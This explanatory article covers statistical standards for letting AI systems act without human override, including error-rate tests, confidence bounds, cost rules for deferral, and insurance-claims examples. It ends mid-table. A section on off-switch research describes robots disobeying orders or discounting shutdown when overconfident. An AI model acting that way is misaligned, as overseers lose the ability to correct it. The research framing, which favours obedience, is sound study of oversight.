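# Statistical standards for letting an AI system act without human override

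## What has to be shown before an AI system acts without human override

An AI system acts without human override when no person is able, or required, to stop, reverse or replace its decisions. Before giving a system this freedom, an organisation has to choose a tolerated error rate, which is the highest long-run share of failures it will accept, and a confidence level, which describes how dependable the test procedure has to be. It then runs the system on test cases and checks whether the results rule out, at that confidence level, an error rate above the tolerated one.

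The German insurer Allianz fully automates some insurance claims and leaves the decision on others to a person. In its German pet insurance, software reads the invoice a customer uploads, AI models compare fields such as the date and policy number with the policy, and uncertain cases go to human experts. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of these claims were fully automated in 2025. In Australia, the company's Project Nemo handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due, and then a person decides on payment. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes this human decision as a deliberate part of the design.

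Suppose Allianz wanted to drop human review of Nemo's claims decisions. One practical reason to do so is that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, as Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Allianz would first need to show how often the agents, with nobody there to catch their errors, would pay a claim they should refuse, refuse one they should pay, or get the amount wrong. The figure it gives for Nemo's success, an 80% cut in processing and settlement time, doesn't measure this.

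### Approval, supervision and no override

Human override comes in degrees. Under case-by-case approval, which engineers call "human in the loop", the system does not act until a person agrees, as in Project Nemo. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* calls this "human on the loop". With no override, the decision takes effect and a person learns of it afterwards, if at all.

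The word "autonomous" does not distinguish between the last two. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons applies it to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. That expressly includes weapons whose operator can override them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that people routinely treat the military categories as the same.

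Software settings can also be a misleading guide to how much human oversight an agent has. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy, from T0 to T4, for AI agents in banks and insurers. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. At T4 the agent acts without approval, software blocks actions outside set limits, and a person finds out afterward. The paper's example is a card-fraud model that accepts or declines payments within milliseconds. A deployment qualifies as T2 only if the logs show reviewers taking time, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If reviewers approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues class the deployment as T3, even if the software requires approval. They suggest occasionally inserting wrong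 proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

This matters for the Nemo question because a reviewer who catches nothing adds no protection, and removing that reviewer changes little except the appearance of control. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 system with a tested fallback to a safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is unreliable. That seems right, but someone would have to measure both systems to know.

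People can sometimes also override a decision after the system has made it. Allianz's pet-insurance customers can always reach a human contact, so a person may still correct a bad outcome. But this depends on somebody noticing the error and objecting to it. Customers have a reason to call if the system underpays them but not if it overpays them, so complaints would be a poor measure of the error rate.

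### A standard for the system, a threshold for the case

People use "threshold" for two different things. A deployment standard is a test result that the system as a whole must reach before an organisation uses it without human override. A handover threshold applies to each case during use. The model, or a separate checking program, gives each output a confidence score that estimates how likely it is to be right, and cases that score below the threshold go to a person.

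The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* describes a typical scheme: outputs with a score above 95% go ahead, those between 70% and 95% may get a further check, and those below 70% get close human attention or a cautious default. Fewer than 95% of the automatic decisions may be right, because many models produce poorly calibrated scores, meaning that outputs with a score of 95% are right much more or much less often than 95% of the time. A model can also give high scores to wrong outputs on unfamiliar cases, and a threshold can stop working when the cases change. Someone therefore has to count the errors among the automatic decisions to find out how accurate they are.

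In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half the cases to choose a handover threshold for each system. They then fixed the threshold and used the other 375 cases to test whether the AI and its human reviewers together met a reliability target. These were held-out cases, which play no part in building a system or choosing its threshold. To pass, the average result had to exceed the target by enough to allow for chance in which cases were sampled. A team that changes the threshold after seeing the held-out results needs fresh cases for another test.

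Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate when they worked alone (72.8% and 72.5% of cases). To qualify at a target of 76%, though, GPT-5.4 had to hand 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Presumably Sonnet 5's confidence scores were a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Using such a target to decide about override can be misleading because the 76% includes the reviewers' work, which Chatrath and colleagues did not observe and assumed to be right 90% of the time. If reviewers take 30% of the cases and get 90% of those right, they contribute 27 percentage points. The AI can then supply the remaining 49 points by being right on only 70% of the cases it handles alone, so the combined system meets its target even though three in ten of the unreviewed decisions are wrong.

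For the claims agent, the error rate that matters is the rate among claims nobody checks. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) limited the error rate among automatically approved cases to 2%, 0.1% and 2% in three streams of past transactions, and found average rates of 1.384%, 0.0134% and 1.931%. Assuming that conditions stayed stable, its method could clear 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of events for automation. Because some automated events were spot-checked, people still looked at 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of all events. A quoted automation rate, the share of cases that a system completes without human review, therefore needs a note on whether spot checks count as review.

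### The statistical terms, with a bent coin

A tester has a bent coin, and tails counts as a failure. The coin's error rate is the unknown share of tails in the long run, under stated tossing conditions. Nobody can observe the long run, so the tester takes a sample of 30 tosses. The tester wants to accept the coin only if its error rate is below 10%, and passes it only if all 30 tosses land heads.

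The null hypothesis is the assumption that a test may reject, in this case that the coin lands tails at least 10% of the time. The coin is therefore considered unacceptable until the tosses show otherwise. The same burden of proof applies to letting an AI system act without human override.

A coin with a 10% error rate can still land heads 30 times in a row by luck. The chance is 0.9^30, or about 4%, and it is smaller for a coin with a higher error rate. Passing a coin whose true error rate is above the tolerated one is a false acceptance. Under this rule, at most about 4% of tests on such coins result in false acceptance.

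After 30 straight heads, the best single guess at the error rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate that the results do not rule out at the chosen confidence level. For this sample, the binomial formula gives a bound of about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure. If the tester repeated the test many times and calculated a new bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true rate.

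A coin that passes the test can have much less than a 95% chance of being good. Suppose a box holds 1,000 coins, of which 990 have an error rate of 10% and ten have a rate of 1%. About 42 of the bad coins and about seven of the good ones will pass, so most of the coins that pass are bad. People need to interpret a test result alongside whatever else they know about the system.

The confidence level is a property of the test. It differs from the confidence score, which a model can assign to a single output without any testing.

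Power is the chance that a system that meets the standard passes the test. The 30-toss rule has low power because it is a strict test on a small sample, so it rejects many good systems along with the bad ones. A coin with an error rate of 1% passes about 74% of the time, and a coin with a rate of 5%, half the permitted level, passes only about 21% of the time.

In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 judgements and agreed with all of them. With so small a sample, the upper bound on the disagreement rate was still about 7%, far too high to be useful in a study concerned with error rates of around 0.5%. Even a tighter bound would have applied only to how often the two models disagreed, and two models can make the same mistake.

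### What counts as one trial

Whoever measures an AI system's error rate has to choose what counts as one trial. It might be a prompt and its answer, a whole task, a single action within a task (such as sending a payment or changing a record) or, for a driverless car, a mile driven. This choice can change the measured error rate more than switching models does.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested language models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance claims and measured each model's performance at several levels. Each claim requires yes-or-no judgements about individual rules, a decision whether to pay, and an amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had the following results:

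| What counts as one trial | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One rule judgement | 95.48% | 4.52% |
| One decision whether to pay | 80.05% | 19.95% |
| The decision and the amount together | 69.72% | 30.28% |
| All the rule judgements in one claim | 36.90% | 63.10% |

If the tolerated error rate were 5%, the model would look acceptable on single rules but fall far short on everything else. Most of the drop from the top row to the bottom occurs because a claim involves about 23 rule judgements on average, and all of them must be right. If errors were independent, a model that is right on 95.48% of rule judgements would get all 23 right in roughly 35% of claims.

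The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Four human claims experts, working on about a tenth of the material, got 93.99% of the rule judgements right, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6-Sol, but they got 96.79% of the payment decisions right, far more than the model did. The claims in *InsClaimBench* are synthetic, and GPT-5.6-Sol itself wrote them from rules that experts and language models had extracted. Using a different writer changed the models' accuracy on payment decisions by at most about one percentage point, but real claim files are messier, so the accuracy levels may not hold for them.

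The claim is the natural unit for evaluating the claims agent, since that is where the customer gains or loses money. Counting a claim as correct only if the agent got every rule right would be too harsh for this purpose, because GPT-5.6-Sol made at least one rule error and still reached the correct payment decision in 48.20% of cases. An agent that can do lasting damage before it answers, for example by deleting a record, needs a separate count of those actions.

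The unit also determines how much evidence there is. The 3,780 claims fall into 375 families, each consisting of a base claim and variants that change selected facts. A model that misreads the base claim may well misread the variants, so the families provide less evidence than 3,780 unrelated claims would. Chatrath and colleagues do not count repeated runs as new cases, and they apply the same caution to groups of cases from one patient, customer or site. These choices must be written down before testing starts, because a developer who chooses the unit afterwards can pick the row of the table that passes.

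Once Allianz had fixed the unit and the limit, it could calculate how many test claims it needed and audit the test set to see whether the claims and answer key resembled the real work. It could also run controlled experiments that vary which claims the agent closes alone, and trials against human handlers to see what the company would be giving up. Driverless cars also have a record of crashes and miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Allianz could keep its reviewers for a while, log every correction they make, and give the agent more freedom as the log grows. People disagree about whether an agent should meet the standard before release or work under limits that apply while it runs.

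## How the tolerated error rate and the confidence level are chosen

An organisation that removes a reviewer saves the cost of the review but takes on the errors the reviewer would have caught. If it can price both, it can calculate how often the AI may be wrong. It can also work out what confidence level the tests must reach by comparing the cost of releasing a bad system with the cost of delaying a good one. Organisations can instead take their limits from human performance, an internal quality target or a safety standard.

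### The cost rule for a single case

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, such as the numerals on cheques. The machine could either name a character or reject it for handling another way, such as manual inspection. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome and showed that the machine should take the action with the lowest expected loss. If all errors carry the same loss, the machine should name a character only when its probability of being right meets a single threshold. Chow analysed this threshold further in 1970. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

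For an insurance claim, let E be the cost of a wrong decision, R the cost of a review, h the probability that the reviewer gets it wrong, and p the probability that the AI gets it right. If the AI acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If a reviewer decides, the cost is R for the reviewer's time plus hE for the mistakes the reviewer makes. The AI should therefore act alone when (1 − p)E is no more than R + hE, which rearranges to:

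p ≥ 1 − h − R/E

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a reviewer's time costs $20 per claim and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. The threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.02, or 96%. At 96%, the AI's errors cost an average of $40 per claim. Review also costs an average of $40 per claim, with $20 for the reviewer's time and $20 for the reviewer's errors. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for the same two costs, a charge for asking the expert and the expert's own mistakes.

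| Cost of an error | Cost of a review | Reviewer's error rate | AI acts alone at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20 | 2% | 96% |
| $1,000 | $20 | 10% | 88% |
| $200 | $20 | 2% | 88% |
| $10,000 | $20 | 2% | 97.8% |

As errors become more expensive, the threshold rises towards 98%, the reviewer's accuracy, but never exceeds it. When errors are very expensive, the price of a review hardly matters, and the decision should go to whoever is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the rule for reviews that cost nothing, and lets the reviewer's reliability vary with the case and over time. If the reviewers in the first row were wrong 6% of the time at the end of a long shift, the threshold would fall from 96% to 92% for those hours.

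The same calculation gives a tolerated error rate for the whole system. Without useful confidence scores from the AI, the insurer cannot pick out the risky claims, so it can only review all of them or none. Dropping review is then worthwhile if the AI's overall error rate is at most h + R/E, which is 4% in the example.

If its scores are accurate, the AI acts alone only on claims it is at least 96% likely to get right. The error rate among unreviewed claims then cannot exceed 4%, as Chow's 1970 paper implies, and it will usually be lower. If half of those claims have a 97% chance of being right and half have 99.5%, the error rate is 1.75%. But even when the average is below 4%, the claims can include a small group that the AI gets wrong 10% of the time, and those should still go to people.

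### What the cost rule assumes

The rule assumes that the AI's confidence scores are calibrated, but many are not. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. However, the rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it matters only which side of the threshold a case falls on, so if the threshold is 80%, cases at 88% and 96% are treated the same.

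Wrongly choosing whether to send a case to review also costs little when the AI's accuracy is close to the threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies when one model should pass a case to a second, and shows that the penalty for a wrong choice grows with the difference between their error probabilities. In the claims example, letting the AI act alone on claims it gets right 95% of the time loses an average of $10 per claim compared with review. The serious danger is a group of claims to which the AI assigns 97% confidence but which it gets right only 80% of the time, since these lose an average of $160 each.

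*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

Separate thresholds also help when some errors are more serious than others. Chow noted in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, and the general form of his rule weights each kind of error separately. Suppose paying a bad claim costs the insurer $400, while refusing a good one costs $2,000 in complaints, legal work and lost customers. Reviews still cost $20, and reviewers are wrong on 2% of both good and bad claims. The AI should pay without review when it is at least 86% sure the claim is good, but refuse without review only when it is at least 98.6% sure the claim is bad. With a single 96% threshold,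 reviewers would see too many payments and too few refusals.

The cost of a review also has to include the cost of the delay to the customer, such as when a $20 review holds up an urgent payment for a week.

### From costs to a confidence level

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to the release of a whole model, comparing an unsafe failure rate with an acceptable one, for example 1% and 0.5%. The evidence ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A test with no failures is more likely if the model is acceptable, so its ratio is below 1. The prior odds are the odds before the test that the model is unsafe.

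Multiplying the prior odds by the evidence ratio gives the odds after the test. Let L be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most 1/L, so the evidence ratio must be at most:

1 / (L × prior odds)

If a wrong release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, the required ratio is 0.01.

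The usual 95% confidence level doesn't take into account the harm of a wrong release or of a delay. The convention comes largely from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 recommended a one-in-twenty cut-off as convenient. It can lead to the opposite decision from Kaur's rule. To rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, a model has to pass 299 test cases in a row, whereas Kaur's rule with L = 100 and even odds requires 915. After 299 clean cases, the evidence ratio is about 0.22, which leaves an 18% chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing it would make sense only if a wrong release were no more than about 4.5 times as bad as a delay.

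Passing 915 cases without a failure gives about 99.99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But a model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 915 only about 1% of the time. Kaur's rule gives the correct weight to a result with no failures once it has been obtained, but requiring no failures in 915 cases would delay nearly every acceptable model. A longer test that allows some failures would have more statistical power.

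The prior odds are the most contestable part of this method. In the box of 990 bad coins and ten good ones, the prior odds that a coin is bad are 99 to 1. With L = 100, the evidence ratio would have to be below 1/9,900, and 30 straight heads gives a ratio of only about 0.057. With the same L, a developer who puts the odds that its model is unsafe at 1 to 100 gets a required ratio of 1, and so needs no favourable evidence. Laboratories using Kaur's reporting template would publish the loss ratio and the prior odds, which at least lets outsiders object to them. A regulator could go further and set the prior odds itself.

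A fixed confidence level avoids this argument, because a regulator and a developer can agree on a test even if they disagree about how good the system is likely to be. But that doesn't justify using 95% for both a spoiled-food claim and a medical device.

### Limits taken from people, quality targets and safety standards

Many people would accept an AI that makes no more errors than the person it replaces. In the cost rule, this amounts to treating reviews as free, which makes the tolerated error rate equal to the human error rate, h. Human experts got 3.21% of the payment decisions wrong in *InsClaimBench*, so that would be the limit for a claims agent. However, equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm, because different claims handlers make different mistakes, while one model can repeat the same mistake on every similar claim before anybody notices.

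An organisation can also simply choose a quality limit. Chatrath and colleagues take the reliability target, 76% in their case study, as an input. Their method looks for the cheapest arrangement of human review that meets the target, and if none does, the agent does not qualify. The method provides no way to judge whether 76% was a sensible target.

The cost rule can help check such a choice by working backwards from the threshold to the cost of an error. If a manager sets the handover threshold at 97.5%, with the same $20 reviews and 2% reviewer error rate as before, that implies an error costs $4,000. If the manager thinks an error costs $500, the threshold is too high.

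Safety engineers often start from an accepted amount of risk per hour. US and European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes (AC 25.1309 and AMC 25.1309) allows each catastrophic failure condition an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators divided that risk among an assumed 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions on each aircraft.

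IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits on failure in bands called safety integrity levels. A hazard analysis determines which level a safety function needs. The limits depend on whether the function operates continuously or often, like a speed control, or only rarely, like an emergency shutdown.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous or frequent use | Probability of failure each time, rare use |
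|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Engineers have to convert an hourly limit into a limit per decision to apply it to an AI system. If a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and any wrong one could cause a catastrophe, a limit of one in a billion per hour becomes one in a trillion per decision. If a separate safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 errors, the limit for the AI rises to one in a billion per decision.

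These figures also apply poorly to AI because engineers developed them mainly for parts that wear out or break at random. Aviation guidance and IEC 61508 address software mistakes largely by requiring certain development and checking methods. A trained model's errors are more like software mistakes than broken parts, since the same kind of input can trigger them repeatedly.

### When a fallible person's override helps

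Under the cost rule, a reviewer who makes mistakes can still be worth having. AI safety researchers have studied the same question from the machine's side, asking when a robot whose goal is to help a person should let that person switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but is unsure how much it is worth to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth zero. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

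For example, suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 units and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 4 units on average. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 9, because that person stops every harmful action. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability h, waiting is worth 9 − 14h, which is better than acting at once as long as h is below about 36%. So a person who errs far more often than the robot can still improve the outcome, because stopping a harmful action prevents 50 units of harm, while blocking a good one loses only 10 units of benefit. If the two mistakes were equally bad and review had no drawbacks of its own, the person's error rate would have to be no higher than the robot's 10%.

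Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive an exact condition for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is the best choice when:

σ² × s > |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess, and s measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value (the average increase in the chance of permission per unit of value). The right-hand side is the expected loss if the human pressed the switch at random. The left-hand side is the benefit of the human's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The paper's example of a harmful override is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's choices would have little to do with how well it is driving, so an off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

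If the robot is certain, σ² is zero and it assigns no value to an override by a fallible human, even if its certainty is mistaken. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to allow a switch-off if it is too sure of what an irrational human wants. An organisation deciding whether to keep human override therefore shouldn't rely on the AI's own estimate of its certainty. Making the system artificially unsure also has a drawback. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty made robots less useful, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

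The off-switch game covers a single decision and assumes that consulting the human has no drawback and that the robot can learn what the human wants only through the switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn the human's preferences from them. They prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well by acting on those inferred preferences as by always obeying, and that always obeying is optimal only if the human never gives a mistaken order. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying some orders, although it also learns more slowly.

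The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations where the model left out features that mattered to the human, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether they are consistent with its model. If a robot using that model would often have disobeyed a human's first order, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This reduced the damage from missing features and did not worsen long-run performance when the model was complete. They conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience.

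For a claims agent, the missing feature might be something a customer said on the phone that never reached the file. The agent's confidence score cannot reflect it, but a reviewer may know it. Comparing average error rates on complete test files would then undervalue the reviewer.

### Errors that people refuse to price

A cost rule doesn't need an exact price for a death or a wrongful imprisonment to settle a single case. Some people object that no sum of money can stand for such harms, and that the rule is therefore the wrong tool. But once an error costs $100,000, a $20 review shifts the threshold by only 0.02 percentage points, so a higher price makes almost no difference. Even if the price were infinite, the AI would still make the decision whenever it was less likely than the reviewer to be wrong.

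Under Kaur's release rule, by contrast, the required evidence ratio falls to zero as L grows without limit, so no finite test can justify release. This happens when delay is counted only as an inconvenience. If people keep making the same decisions during the delay and their errors also kill, those deaths count as harm from delay, and L may be modest even though no amount of money can make up for a death.

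An organisation can also limit errors without putting a dollar value on them. Chow's 1957 paper offers a version of the rule that fixes the share of cases sent for review and minimises errors given that share. A hospital with enough clinicians to review 30% of cases would send them the 30% on which the AI is least likely to be right. The choice of 30% still implies a trade-off between clinicians' time and errors. An average can conceal rare disasters, so Chatrath and colleagues allow a separate limit on severe losses, such as a cap on the probability of a loss above a set size or on the average loss in the worst cases.

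Choosing a tolerated error rate and a confidence level does not address the objection that a machine should not make the decision at all. A defendant may have a claim to be judged by a person who can hear an explanation and answer for the verdict, even if that person is wrong more often. A society that accepts this claim would keep the human override however well the AI performed.

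## What a binomial test on test data establishes

Suppose Allianz tests its claims agent on 400 held-out claims and finds that it decided two of them wrongly, an observed error rate of 0.5%. Under an exact binomial test at 95% confidence, the agent passes if the tolerated error rate is 2% but fails if it is 1%, even though an agent with a 1% error rate would average four errors in 400 claims.

The test treats the 400 claims like tosses of the bent coin, so they must be a random sample of the work the agent will do. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy would be 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with those numbers reversed, and 90.7% on the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany. The claims must also be independent of each other, and several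 claims from one storm may not be.

### The exact test

The null hypothesis is that the agent's true error rate is at or above the tolerated rate, p₀. If each of n cases goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of exactly i errors is:

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are errors, and the rest of the formula is the probability of any one of those patterns. If the tester finds k errors, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer errors when the true error rate is exactly p₀. It is the sum of the formula from i = 0 to i = k. Higher error rates make such a low count even less likely, so the tester only has to check p₀. The agent passes at 95% confidence if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

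| Errors in 400 claims | Chance if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 1.03% | 14.6% |
| 2 or fewer (the p-value) | 1.31% | 23.7% |

With a 2% standard the p-value is 0.013, and the agent passes. With a 1% standard the p-value is 0.24, and the agent fails, since an agent that errs on 1% of claims would do at least this well in almost a quarter of tests.

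Error counts are whole numbers, so the false acceptance rate is usually a little under 5%. With 400 claims and a 2% standard, an agent passes with three errors (p = 0.041) but fails with four (p = 0.097). An agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% therefore passes 4.1% of the time. Under the 1% standard, an agent fails with one error (p = 0.09), so it has to get all 400 claims right.

### The upper confidence bound

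The tester can repeat this calculation for other standards, using the same two errors in 400:

| Tolerated error rate | p-value | Verdict at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.68 | Fail |
| 1% | 0.24 | Fail |
| 1.5% | 0.061 | Fail |
| 1.57% | 0.05 | Borderline |
| 2% | 0.013 | Pass |
| 3% | 0.0005 | Pass |

The p-value falls as the allowed error rate rises, and it reaches 0.05 at an error rate of about 1.57%. This rate is the upper confidence bound. The agent passes any standard above it and fails any below it. Finding the bound is the same calculation as the test run in reverse, starting from a probability of 0.05 and solving for the error rate.

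C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the formula for an interval with two ends. For an upper bound alone, U is the error rate that satisfies:

C(n, 0)(1 − U)ⁿ + C(n, 1)U(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k)Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α

Here α is 1 minus the confidence level, or 0.05 at 95% confidence. Software solves the equation with the beta distribution, a family of probability curves for quantities between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, U is the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), or Beta(3, 398) in this example.

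Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For two errors in 400, the upper end is 1.79%, which is a one-sided 97.5% bound. An agent held to a 1.7% standard would pass with the one-sided 95% bound but fail with the upper end of the two-sided interval. A tester who wants the one-sided 95% bound can request a two-sided 90% interval and use its upper end.

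In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes one-sided bounds for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Each serious kind of mistake, such as a wrong amount or a lost minus sign, has its own limit, so good results on other fields cannot offset too many of these mistakes. Lonkar requires organisations to set the limits before they look at the test results, because a limit set afterwards can be chosen so that the system passes. For example, Allianz could have seen a bound of 1.57% and then chosen a standard of 1.6%.

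### When the test finds no errors

With no errors, only the first term of the equation remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* rearranges this to:

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 400 claims without an error, the 95% bound is 0.746%. When n is large, 1 − α^(1/n) is close to −ln(α)/n, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is approximately 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, but medical writers had discussed it since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

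Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. In smaller samples the rule overstates the bound, giving 30% for ten cases instead of the exact 25.9%. With no errors, the rule's numerator is 3 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. At 95% confidence, it rises to about 4.7, 6.3 and 7.8 for one, two and three errors, so each additional error in 400 claims raises the bound by roughly 0.4 percentage points.

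A test with no failures in n trials gives little information about failure rates much lower than 3/n. AdvBench, a public benchmark that tests whether AI models produce harmful output, has 520 prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05% and finds that 520 prompts with no harmful output give an evidence ratio of 0.77, which barely distinguishes the two rates.

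The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that figure gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives about 5%. The upper bound was cautious about false positives, but using it understated her risk of having the disorder.

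The same caution applies to the cost rule for dropping human review, because that rule uses expected costs. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, the bound of 1.57% implies an expected loss of $15.70 per claim, whereas the observed rate implies $5. An insurer that used the bound in its cost calculation would add a safety margin without stating its size.

### What a failed test shows

When the agent fails the 1% standard, the test has neither ruled out an error rate of 1% or more nor shown that the rate is that high. To show that the rate is too high, the tester would have to reverse the null hypothesis, assuming a rate of at most 1%, and find enough errors to make that assumption implausible. With 400 claims, that takes at least nine errors, so a result of one to eight errors fails the standard without showing that the agent is too error-prone.

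Many good agents would fail the 1% standard. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, passes only 13% of the time, because it has to get all 400 claims right. Even an agent that errs on average once in 1,000 claims fails a third of the time. Under the 2% standard, the agent with the 0.5% rate passes 86% of the time. A longer test would separate good agents from bad ones more reliably under the 1% standard.

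Although the agent failed the test, the result is mild evidence in its favour. The probability of exactly two errors in 400 is 14.6% if the true error rate is 1% and 27.1% if it is 0.5%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.54, so the result roughly halves the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. Allianz could still reasonably keep its human reviewers, because the standard places the burden of proof on the agent, and two errors in 400 do not meet it.

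### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

A p-value of 0.013 means that an agent with a 2% error rate would have a 1.3% chance of doing at least this well on the test. It is not the probability that the agent's error rate is 2% or more, which also depends on how likely the various error rates were beforehand, as with the box of mostly bad coins.

The same distinction applies to the bound. Suppose Allianz later checks 100,000 claims and finds an error rate of 3% under unchanged conditions. The bound of 1.57% was wrong, which can happen in up to 5% of tests at a 95% confidence level. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible intervals, which do give the probability that the true rate lies within them.

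Getting such a probability requires Bayesian statistics. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the error rate before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution Beta(a, b), which has an average of a/(a + b) and carries about as much weight as having already seen a errors in a + b cases. After k errors in n new cases, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is:

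Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The analyst just adds the new errors to a and the new correct decisions to b. For two errors in 400 claims, three different priors give these results:

| Belief before the test | Average error rate after it | 95% chance that the rate is below | Chance of a rate below 1% | Chance of a rate below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All error rates equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | 0.75% | 1.56% | 76% | 98.7% |
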